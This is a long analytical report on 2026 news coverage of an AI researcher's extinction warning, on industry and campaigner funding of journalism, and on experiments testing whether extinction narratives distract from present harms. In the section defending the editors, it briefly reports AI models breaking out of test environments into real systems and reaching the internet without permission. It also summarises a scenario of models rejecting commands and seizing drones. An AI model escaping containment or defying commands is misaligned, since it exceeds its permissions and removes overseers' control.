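Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere and the journalists let everyone down. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face hack, and Ball thinks the interviewer should have asked whether he had any other evidence. No one seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his number, either. Ball argues that laws are urgently needed to deal with fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated child abuse images, and that talk of the apocalypse could obscure these problems.

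His point about the number is hard to answer. Nolan came closest to putting it in context, by citing a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10 percent when the question was specifically about losing control. The survey shows that Hubinger was not an outlier, but not where anybody's figure comes from. PBS did better than CNN at explaining how extinction could happen. Its presenter asked, and Ramkumar described models that train themselves, learn to reject commands and gain control of drones or robots. Ramkumar was summarizing other people's scenarios, but viewers could at least see how many steps were needed.

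None of these critics counted stories to check whether the coverage displaced reporting on other harms. The Inquirer's report mentioned power bills, lost jobs and the strain that data centres put on local resources, and Axios ended its story on the same subjects. To show displacement, someone would have to find that stories about such harms became rarer or less prominent after 8 September. Ball also quotes Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, as saying that tweets like these always get huge coverage, but Sharma's million views suggest otherwise.

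Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), which a Maryland radio station's website carried on 19 September, made the opposite complaint, accusing the networks of embracing panic. Its best example is NBC's *Today*, which opened on 14 September with the words "Doomsday warning!" and went on to mention "apocalyptic outcomes". The criticism of the tone is fair, but it is less convincing because Fox's own *Special Report* interviewed Coxon on the first day and promoted the interview with the words "ultimate super weapon" in capitals.

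Other writers mostly wanted more information. *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (Linehan, 2026), in *The Irish Times*, found that coverage of the debate left people without enough answers. A friend on a local arts desk asked Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, what to do about the impending apocalypse, and Forlini realised that she couldn't tell her. Forlini complained that Coxon offered no proof and no proposal that a legislator could act on. Ian Krietzberg, who covers AI for Puck News, said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he had revealed nothing private about them.

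The complaint about proposals applies partly to the coverage, since Coxon had mentioned a temporary ban and told the *Journal* that governments should intervene. Krietzberg's objection is stronger. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower in the headline of a story in which he said he had not seen Anthropic cut corners on safety. A whistleblower normally exposes something hidden, but Coxon was repeating in public what his industry already partly admitted, and Gizmodo called it "not-at-all breaking news".

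### Why editors were right to run it

Even so, the warning followed other signs of concern within the industry. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and one of Meta's models had reached the internet without permission. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of slowing development. Coxon, Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signatories. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki had published a call for "extreme caution".

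The incidents show that companies had trouble containing their models during tests, but they don't establish a 10 percent chance of extinction. Ball quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the July hack on OpenAI's poor security. A newspaper that agreed with her would still have had good reason to cover Coxon, who had just left a company with similar problems.

Despite her complaints, Forlini thought that credible people inside the industry needed to speak, and that Coxon might make it easier for others to do so. He had also given up Anthropic shares to do it, leaving two months before they would have vested, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. Hubinger's reply was arguably bigger news. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach two trillion dollars, and the person in charge of its alignment research had written that it had no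 plan for controlling what it was racing to build. An editor who thought his 10 percent figure was a guess could still put that statement on the front page.

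## How do AI companies and campaigners steer coverage?

Some of Coxon's critics suspected that investors in Anthropic had arranged his warning, and others that the press was helping the industry sell a fantasy. Nobody has proved either claim, but AI companies and campaigners do try to influence the news. For each group, the main questions are what they give journalists, what they pay for, what story they want told, and whether coverage changed as a result. Their payments and stated aims are fairly well documented, but there is little evidence that either group changed the coverage.

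### OpenAI buys a talk show

OpenAI supplies reporters with announcements, briefings and safety reports, and on 2 April 2026 it also bought a talk show, TBPN (Technology Business Programming Network). Two entrepreneurs, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, stream the show for three hours every weekday. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), an NPR story, reported that it had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 on YouTube. The audience is small but includes founders, investors and executives. Sam Altman calls TBPN his favourite tech show, and he invested in Coogan's first company.

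In a message to staff that OpenAI (2026) published, the executive Fidji Simo promised that the hosts would still choose their own guests and make their own editorial decisions. She also put the show in OpenAI's strategy organisation, under its policy chief, Chris Lehane, and looked forward to using the team's "comms and marketing instincts" outside the programme. Helping with OpenAI's marketing would conflict with the hosts' editorial independence, because it would give Coogan and Hays a reason to go easy on the company even if nobody told them to.

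Simo openly described the coverage OpenAI would like: a "constructive conversation" about the changes AI brings, with "builders and people using the technology at the center". That preference concerns who speaks as well as the tone. Someone denied a mortgage by an automated system, for example, would not be at the center, because they are neither a builder nor, in the usual sense, a user.

American companies have long owned or sponsored media. General Electric sponsored a television series hosted by Ronald Reagan in the 1950s, and Microsoft launched MSNBC with NBC in 1996. The historian Margaret O'Mara told NPR that OpenAI seemed to be trying to control the conversation among industry insiders. She also said that viewers might take TBPN less seriously if it came to look like a company mouthpiece.

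The purchase could still affect other outlets indirectly, because the executives and investors who watch TBPN are the kind of people technology reporters call for quotes. A more direct check would be to count the critics of OpenAI who appeared on the show in the months before and after April 2026, and compare how the hosts treated them. The episodes are public, so this would take time but little money.

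### Money for local news

OpenAI also pays for journalism that it doesn't own. The table shows some of its main commitments.

| Recipient | Date | Cash | Products or credits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project | 2023 | $5 million | Up to $5 million | AI tools for nonprofit local newsrooms |
| Axios Local | January 2025 | Undisclosed | Some AI tools | Four new city newsrooms for three years |
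| American Journalism Project | July 2026 | $5 million | $3 million | Wider access and shared tools |
| Lenfest Institute | September 2026 | $5 million | $5 million | AI engineers at local news organisations |
| Two journalism schools | September 2026 | None announced | More than 400 ChatGPT subscriptions | Access for students and staff |

Up to $13 million of the $28 million in commitments with published amounts is in credits for OpenAI's own products. Credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and newsrooms that use them learn to work with its software.

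Almost none of this money is for reporting on AI. American Journalism Project's *The Product & AI Studio expands with renewed OpenAI support* (2026) gives translation, fundraising letters and summaries of school meetings as examples. One newsroom developed a way to translate articles using a language model and human checks, and another later used it to publish urgent information during the Los Angeles fires. OpenAI's Tom Rubin told Axios (*OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*) that such partnerships serve the company's mission and show that the technology can benefit society. They also give OpenAI good stories about AI. When OpenAI announced the original grant in 2023, it said one aim was to open "lines of dialogue" with local news.

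Axios depends most directly on OpenAI. In January 2025, Nieman Lab reported that OpenAI would pay for Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, the first time it had funded newsrooms directly. The previous April, Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, had complained about the "welfare-state mentality" of media companies that begged OpenAI and Google for money, though he said he would be happy to take a check. He said Axios planned to keep the four newsrooms going if OpenAI stopped paying after three years.

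The money has not stopped these outlets from publishing bad news about AI companies. Axios interviewed Coxon and called him a whistleblower. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026), which gets support through the Lenfest programme, reported in July that *The New York Times* and 16 other media organisations had accused OpenAI in court of withholding evidence. But these examples only rule out a simple deal in which outlets take the money and publish no bad news. An editor who relies on OpenAI for next year's budget might still choose a gentler headline or decide against a long investigation, and neither decision would be visible in the published coverage.

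Other donations have fewer conditions. The OpenAI Foundation gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026, with community journalism among its three priorities. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's tools or none. That weakens the suspicion that the foundation is buying customers, though it could still gain goodwill.

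OpenAI also reaches individual journalists. On 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI (2026) announced its subscriptions for journalism schools. It also mentioned training sessions at four journalists' conferences that year, and a programme with a global publishers' association that had served more than 165 newsrooms. A reporter who attends such a session may understand AI better, and may also learn OpenAI's way of describing it.

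### Licences and lawsuits

Under a licence, a publisher lets OpenAI use its articles, usually for money, and ChatGPT can then summarise and link to them. Deck (2024) reports that the Lenfest grants, by contrast, give OpenAI no direct access to the recipient papers' archives. By January 2025, OpenAI had various kinds of partnership with 19 publishers and news organisations, including AP, *The Atlantic* and *Le Monde*.

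AP's partnership didn't stop its reporters from writing that rogue models had broken free from human control. Publishers that sue OpenAI also have a conflict of interest. *The New York Times*, which has been suing the company since late 2023, would benefit if readers and judges thought badly of OpenAI. Readers can allow for either kind of conflict if the article discloses it, as Axios did at the end of its report on the local news grants.

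Licences start on known dates, so they would make a good test of whether money changes coverage. Suppose critical stories fall from 40 to 34 percent of OpenAI coverage at publishers that sign, and from 42 to 41 percent at publishers that neither sign nor sue. Since the share fell one point without a licence, a licence could account for at most about five of the six points, and possibly fewer, because publishers that already like OpenAI may be readier to sign. There seems to be no such study of AI coverage.

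### A reporter nobody could find

In April 2026, a reporter calling himself Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI advocacy group, for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Chen wrote for a site called *The Wire by Acutus* and offered only a written interview. In Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Tyler Johnston reported that searches found nobody by that name connected with the site. He also reported that the site had published AI-generated articles attacking the industry's critics, and he found links between it and Targeted Victory, a consulting firm that he says is central to a $125 million political operation by OpenAI.

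If he is right, this goes well beyond giving reporters material, because it supplies the reporters too. But Johnston's headline is rightly cautious ("appears to be funding it"), and he has a stake in the story because OpenAI had subpoenaed his group. Super PACs, the American campaign funds that can raise unlimited money, must report their donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission. Those filings could confirm that a fund paid the firm, but they wouldn't show what the firm did with the money. The site's effect on other news is also unknown. Calvin noticed something odd about the email and passed it on, and the attempt became a story about the industry's tactics.

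### Letters made for the news

Campaigners steer coverage by creating events for journalists to report. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, published the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The Center for AI Safety followed in May with its statement on extinction. Both fit the historian Daniel Boorstin's definition of a "pseudo-event", an occasion that exists mainly to be reported. The term doesn't imply that they were insincere, since it also covers ordinary press conferences.

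The extinction statement suited the news well. It is 22 words long, so a reporter could print all of it, and it compares AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included people famous enough to name in a headline. But it performs only two of Entman's four functions. It defines a problem and calls for the world to make it a priority, but it identifies no cause and assigns no blame. This helps explain how the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all sign it. None of them had signed the pause letter, which blamed a race between AI laboratories and called on them to stop.

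Both letters got plenty of attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by campaigners and pollsters, calls the extinction statement the most successful effort of its kind with the media and the public. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out in late May 2023. But search volume was very low even then, and searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Existential risk was also far from dominant in the articles that Allaham and colleagues collected from 2022 to 2024. The letters seem to have briefly put extinction on many front pages without making it the usual subject of AI news.

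### Reporters on a grant

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022, pays reporters. Its *Fellowship* page describes three months of training followed by nine months in a newsroom, on a salary of $75,000 to $135,000 depending on experience and location. Past hosts include *Time*, CBS News and *MIT Technology Review*. This is a large information subsidy for a newsroom that is laying people off, because it covers the reporter's time, the most expensive part of an article.

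Most of the Tarbell Center's money comes from people who worry about AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists almost $26 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89 percent. It manages the fortunes of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz signed the extinction statement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and the Future of Life Institute, gave 8 percent, and the EA Infrastructure Fund gave 2 percent. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI a grave danger. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or about 0.6 percent.

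Companies and campaigners are not entirely separate. The media journalist Max Tani describes Open Philanthropy as having ties to Anthropic, so OpenAI's allies can portray Tarbell as a friend of a competitor. Tani also reports that Tarbell fellows have written critically about Anthropic.

In October 2026, Tarbell expanded from paying individuals to paying institutions. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, broke the news that it would spend that sum by the end of 2027. It had previously committed about $400,000 in small grants over four years. The money can go to newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI, as Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, explains. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, adds that $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR podcast with Kevin Roose,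 who had covered the extinction statement for *The New York Times*, and Casey Newton of Platformer. NPR's desk for reporting on power and influence got $250,000. (Abu-Fadel's article is a rewrite of Tani's, drafted by a language model and edited by people.)

Six days before Tani's report, Nieman Lab reported that OpenAI was giving Lenfest a new $10 million, half of it in credits. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, notes that OpenAI is the only funder of this round. OpenAI pays newsrooms to use AI, while Tarbell pays the same amount for them to cover it, so Tarbell's money is more likely to affect what the public reads about AI.

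Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, says that one firewall separates donors from Tarbell's work and another separates Tarbell from the newsrooms. Such firewalls can stop a donor from requesting or killing a story, but they can't make the choice of subject neutral. Tarbell's priorities for the new fund include the leading AI companies and how they and their political allies influence American politics. Those are good subjects, but a full account of who influences AI policy would also have to cover Coefficient Giving. Tarbell also chooses and trains the fellows before any editor gives them an assignment, and it publishes its own outlet, Transformer, with money mainly from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* acknowledges some core views and promises open debate beyond them, as well as independence from its funders.

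Groups that promote the present-harms frame also pay reporters. The Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit, gives its AI Accountability Fellows up to $25,000 each. In 2026 it chose nine journalists to investigate surveillance, government decision-making systems, and infrastructure such as data centres. Its funders include the MacArthur and Ford foundations, Humanity AI, the Park Foundation, Luminate and Omidyar Network. The eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife, Pam, set up the last two. Money made in technology therefore funds much of the criticism of it, whichever danger the critics emphasise.

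These nine grants total at most $225,000, less than half of what Tarbell gave to a single podcast. But the Pulitzer Center is more explicit about wanting results. It says in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* that every fellow will write a plan for getting the findings to communities and policymakers. It also says earlier fellows' work led to new legislation in Brazil and provided evidence used in lawsuits. If so, that is stronger evidence of an effect than Tarbell or OpenAI can offer, but the effect is on laws and courts rather than the rest of the press, and the claim comes from the organisation that paid for the work.

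The announcement also accuses big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing stories about inevitability and extinction. The Pulitzer Center also gives grants to journalists. It can fairly reply that its fellows don't investigate it, whereas OpenAI pays news organisations that have to report on OpenAI.

### The complaint to NBC

In October 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News wrote a story that OpenAI disliked. *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that the company had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it. OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of its legal battle with Elon Musk, but the nonprofits called them far too broad and thought the company was trying to intimidate them.

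Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about who had paid the author, rather than about the reporting. Its representatives pointed out that Tarbell took money from the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. After that, NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

OpenAI was right that the story should have disclosed the institute's funding from the start. The institute had provided only a small part of Tarbell's money, but readers can't judge whether a tie matters if they don't know it exists. Still, the tie doesn't make the story wrong. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked about the complaint. Crosson told him that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting rather than address its findings. People familiar with the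 arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media said the fellows answered to editors there, not to Tarbell.

Around the time Tani began asking questions, the conservative *Washington Examiner* published another critical article, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed the work of Tarbell's 2025 fellows, who numbered 16, up from seven the year before, and found that they often wrote about AI safety and regulation. Its list of Tarbell's donors included the Survival and Flourishing Fund as well as Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and the EA Infrastructure Fund. The timing raises the question of whether someone was offering journalists a story about Tarbell, but Tani doesn't show that anyone was.

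The *Examiner*'s list of topics only partly fits its accusation. It includes AI models that mislead their users, which is close to the loss-of-control frame, but most of the rest concerns present harms: chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry, leaked data and the energy that data centres use. Little of the list is about extinction, so it is weak evidence that donors who fear extinction were paying for stories about it. The *Examiner* anticipates this objection and argues that such topics also suit the safety movement, but by that standard almost any critical story about AI would count as evidence for its accusation.

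The review also has no comparison group. Reporters on the AI beat write about chatbots and deepfakes whoever pays them, so the list doesn't show what Tarbell added. A better test would compare each fellow's stories with those of a colleague on the same desk, with the names removed before anyone judges them. If the fellows wrote more often about loss of control or called more sources from the safety movement, that would suggest Tarbell had influenced them, though it may attract people who already have those interests.

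Tani admires much of the fellows' work, but thinks editors should hesitate to host journalists paid by an organisation with a point of view on a huge story. His employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing anything by them. He asked a leading expert on nonprofit media ethics for an opinion, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

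NBC's disclosure is also the clearest case of outside pressure changing a published article in this whole contest, and the pressure came from OpenAI.

### Eighteen messages

Some campaigners test several frames and choose the one that works best. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans in October 2025 which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

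Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling, so they saw each message about three times overall. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, those about children also did very well, and those about existential risk came last.

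The method forces people to choose, so they can't rate everything highly. But it measures only relative appeal, because every question produces one winner and one loser. Some theme has to come last even if all six would lead people to contact their representatives. The results also show only what respondents said would move them. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the problem with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

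Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which was about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme matters more than wording, but this result suggests that wording can matter a lot, and a better-written warning about extinction might have done better too.

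The abstract also overstates the result by ranking existential risk last "across all demographics", and the summary on the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* page repeats this claim. In the detailed results, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The researchers have an interest in the outcome. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, for the campaign agency Blue State and for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, so the test confirmed its own advice. But the researchers also found that early warnings of mortal danger, which they write had moved them to act, did not move most people. Their willingness to report this suggests they were not just trying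 to flatter their own cause.

The paper has weaknesses as a study of the public, but it is good evidence of campaigners' strategy. Its aim is still to get governments to prevent catastrophe. It recommends talking about jobs and children, on the expectation that public anger about those subjects will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which could then cover extreme risks as well. It acknowledges that this may not work, and that politicians might stop at age limits for chatbots.

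A reporter who gets a pitch about children and chatbots may be hearing from a campaigner whose main worry is extinction. The pitch is honest if the harm is real and the campaigner describes it accurately. But a researcher can't infer a campaigner's motives from the frame. If news coverage shifts from loss of control to present harms, the shift could come partly from people who fear loss of control most.

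### Is doom a sales pitch?

Many critics believe that AI companies spread fear of their own products in order to sell them. The Pulitzer Center's remark about extinction narratives is one version of this claim, and the Canadian researchers made another when they called the pause letter promotion. Spreading fear could make commercial sense in several ways, although businesses such as airlines don't advertise the dangers of their products. Each of these explanations can be checked against what AI companies do.

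Warning that AI is dangerous might also advertise how powerful it is. A model that could take over the world could presumably also do routine office work, and investors may want a share of anything so important. Anthropic is the best example. It has made the danger of AI central to its public identity, and it was preparing to sell shares at an enormous valuation in the same month that its staff said AI could kill everyone. That doesn't show that the warnings raised the price, because buyers might value Anthropic for its products and merely tolerate the warnings.

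OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face hack doesn't fit well with the idea that AI companies try to impress people by frightening them. The hack would have suited that purpose very well, but OpenAI gave its announcement a bland title, and journalists added the word "rogue" themselves. OpenAI did use the occasion to promote its technology, by inviting defenders to apply for access to powerful models, but it didn't talk about the end of the world.

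Another possible motive is that large companies could gain from alarm that leads to expensive rules, because smaller competitors would find those rules harder to afford. A $5 million safety audit would take 0.05 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion a year, but half of revenue at a start-up with $10 million. Several heads of large AI companies have signed warnings or called for slower development. After Coxon resigned, the Daily Wire accused Anthropic of having this motive.

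But much of the industry has opposed both the rules and the alarm. Tani describes investors and technologists, championed by OpenAI, who dismiss some of the fears as science fiction and say that private companies already balance safety against the race with China. He writes that OpenAI and its allies were trying to "brighten the dark portrait" of AI in the media. OpenAI complained about a reporter's indirect link to the Future of Life Institute, whose work would help the company if it wanted the public to be afraid. OpenAI's purchase of TBPN, a show whose main selling point is optimism, would also make little sense if gloom were good for business.

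A company might also prefer talk of extinction because it distracts people from lawsuits, lost jobs and electricity bills. The message test gives critics some support for this view, since if extinction really is the theme least likely to make people contact their representatives, it is the safest danger for a company to discuss. This doesn't show that any company reasoned that way, and counts of AI news give little sign that extinction has crowded out other harms. If companies do use extinction as a distraction, it is also unclear why OpenAI spends so much effort on changing the subject to AI's benefits.

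The histories of some people who warn about AI risk also count against the idea that the warnings are marketing. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, so he no longer stood to gain from them if the warnings promoted the company. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in a February 2015 blog post, months before OpenAI existed and years before it had anything to sell. He may have found the belief useful later, but he can't have invented it to promote ChatGPT.

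So the claim is a weak explanation of why people in AI companies warn about extinction, but a more plausible one of which warnings the companies promote. If colleagues already hold sincere fears, a press office only has to decide whose to promote, and when. A chief executive could sign the extinction statement, which blamed nobody, more easily than a demand to stop work.

Researchers could look for this by comparing the dates of company warnings with the dates of product launches, funding rounds and votes on regulation. Warnings that cluster before votes on rules the company supports would fit the regulation motive, though executives may also speak out then because reporters are asking. Private messages would be better evidence. If executives sound calm about extinction in private and frightened in public, the critics are right. Some of those messages may become public, because Musk's lawsuit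 against OpenAI and the publishers' copyright cases let lawyers demand internal documents.

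## What does repetition do to public opinion and debate?

Companies and campaigners spend money on the news because they expect it to change what people think and what governments do. Critics of AI coverage expect this too, and fear that a few repeated stories leave the public unable to discuss AI properly. Testing either belief requires studying the audience, because the articles alone can't show whether coverage has these effects.

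Public deliberation means people with different views exchanging reasons about what to do. For that, they need news coverage that tells them what might be wrong and what the options are, quotes more than one kind of person, and gives reasons as well as conclusions. These needs suggest four tests, which the table applies to the invented blackout.

| Test | What to look for | Coverage that would fail |
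|---|---|---|
| Range of problems | Several accounts of what went wrong | Every story is about a machine that ignored an order |
| Range of remedies | Several things that somebody could do | The only choice is between halting AI and carrying on |
| Range of speakers | People with different knowledge and interests | Nobody asks the repair crews or the households |
| Reasons | Grounds that a reader could check or dispute | An expert puts the risk at 10 percent and nobody asks why |

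It makes sense to apply the tests to several weeks of coverage, because hardly any single article could pass all four. More variety isn't always better. A newspaper that gave equal space to the theory that aliens caused the blackout would widen the range of problems without helping anyone, so the test of reasons has to limit the other three.

Counts of AI news suggest that the press covers problems fairly well. It does worse at reporting the reasons behind claims, at least in September 2026, when reporters repeated Evan Hubinger's estimate of extinction risk without finding out how he had arrived at it. But coverage can fall short without doing harm if readers get their ideas elsewhere, so each supposed effect on the public needs its own evidence. Researchers have measured some effects. Others are plausible but supported only by indirect evidence, and several are untested.

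### The distraction argument

The best-known claim is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In 2023, a *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made a similar argument in Scientific American that year. Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that thought experiments about superintelligence might distract people because they are vivid and easy to talk about, which doesn't mean that superintelligence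 is the greatest risk.

These critics make two claims. The first is that readers who learn to fear extinction will worry less about a biased hiring program. The second is that editors, funders and lawmakers will have less time for the hiring program, even if readers worry about it as much as ever. Evidence against the first claim doesn't settle the second.

### Five headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments to test whether such narratives draw people's attention away from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people. Nobody took part twice.

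Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. The first group's headlines all presented AI as a threat to human existence, the second's covered present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's covered AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in the tone or politics of the source.

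Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Not every experiment used all three ratings.

The extinction headlines made people more afraid of extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised AI's rated capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. (On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the evidence for a rise was weaker.) For the distraction argument, what matters is how the same headlines changed people's ratings of present harms:

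| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

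A p-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted theirs because they were testing dozens of hypotheses, and some would look true by luck. By the usual 0.05 standard, only the first row shows a clear effect, and it is the opposite of distraction. Reading about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms too.

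The drop of 0.42 is the only result that favours the critics. It just misses the standard, and it didn't reappear in the third experiment. That experiment's figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a drop of 0.42 there is very unlikely, but a drop of 0.1 is plausible. The second experiment differed in that half its participants were British and each person rated one randomly chosen statement instead of all of them. A small effect on how serious people think present harms would be is still possible.

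Extinction headlines have been shown to raise fear of extinction, and there is fairly good evidence that brief exposure to them doesn't displace readers' other worries. This isn't very surprising, since a new reason to distrust a technology doesn't usually make people trust it more in other respects.

Hoes and Gilardi also conclude that people are much more concerned about present harms than existential ones, but the ratings support this less clearly. Participants thought present harms were more likely and more within AI's capabilities, but they gave both kinds of risk about the same score for impact. Human extinction would presumably have a greater impact than a biased hiring program, so it isn't clear what the impact scale measured. Participants could also score every risk highly because they rated each one separately, whereas a government with one inspection team has to choose which risks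 to address.

### Outside the experiment

Hoes was cautious about the result, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems. Such discussion might still reduce that attention in at least three ways.

The experiments didn't test repeated exposure. Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from seeing Jacob Coxon on television for nine days. The effect of such stories might build up as people hear them again, or wear off within a day. The participants had also lived through the coverage of the extinction statement in 2023. By February 2024, that coverage might already have distracted everyone it was going to distract, in which case five more headlines would change little.

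Extinction stories could also plausibly displace coverage of present harms by taking up news space. The control group read nothing, whereas an extinction story on a front page takes the place of another story. If a newspaper that runs ten AI stories a week switches three of them from benefits offices and hiring software to extinction, its readers may care as much as before about each unfair decision they read about, but read about fewer of them. However, the American study of media storms found that outlets slightly increased their other coverage of a topic once a storm on it began, so extinction stories could also bring present harms into the paper.

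The third is lawmakers' attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The record since 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed five months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and displaced workers as well as tests of powerful models. Britain's AI Safety Summit, held the same week, focused on the most advanced systems.

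Much of the time, AI's dangers may compete for attention less with each other than with other political issues. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) reports that when senior congressional staff were asked in April 2026 to name the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterm elections, 93 percent included inflation and the cost of living, and 6 percent included AI or data centres. If any of them ignored bias in hiring software that spring, the cost of living was probably a bigger reason than the risk of extinction. These answers predate the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation, so they may have changed since.

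### Do frames change support for rules?

A frame suggests a remedy, so people who read different frames might want different laws. The research on AI has not quite answered whether they do. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policy and about a petition for responsible development, but they evaluate only the three ratings in their article. In their message test, campaigners and pollsters measured what people said would move them to act, but not which rules they wanted afterwards.

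*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used survey answers to map which attitudes go together. Whether people supported legal requirements depended heavily on whether they thought existing European rules went far enough. Among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, attitudes seemed more tied to ideology and emotion, while support for rules among those who saw it as an opportunity had more to do with their judgement of the policies themselves. If that is right, frightening and hopeful stories might lead people to think about regulation differently. But participants already held these views when they were surveyed, so the study can't show that any article produced them or could move someone from one group to the other.

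*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of which rules people prefer, asked participants before its experiment began to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Researchers could test news frames in the same way, using the three versions of the blackout story. They would first ask everyone about regulation, then give each person one version or a bare list of the facts, and then ask whether they favoured a halt to more powerful models, a fine for the supplier or public money for testing. If readers of the negligence story favoured a fine and readers of the loss-of-control story favoured a halt, the frame would have changed which remedy they preferred, because the event was the same. Another group should read two versions together, since people who follow the news often meet competing accounts, which may weaken each other's effects.

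No one has yet run a test like this on AI news, but the effect is plausible. A story that opens with the supplier's testers would probably make more readers want to fine the supplier than a story that never mentions the testers.

### Polls before and after September

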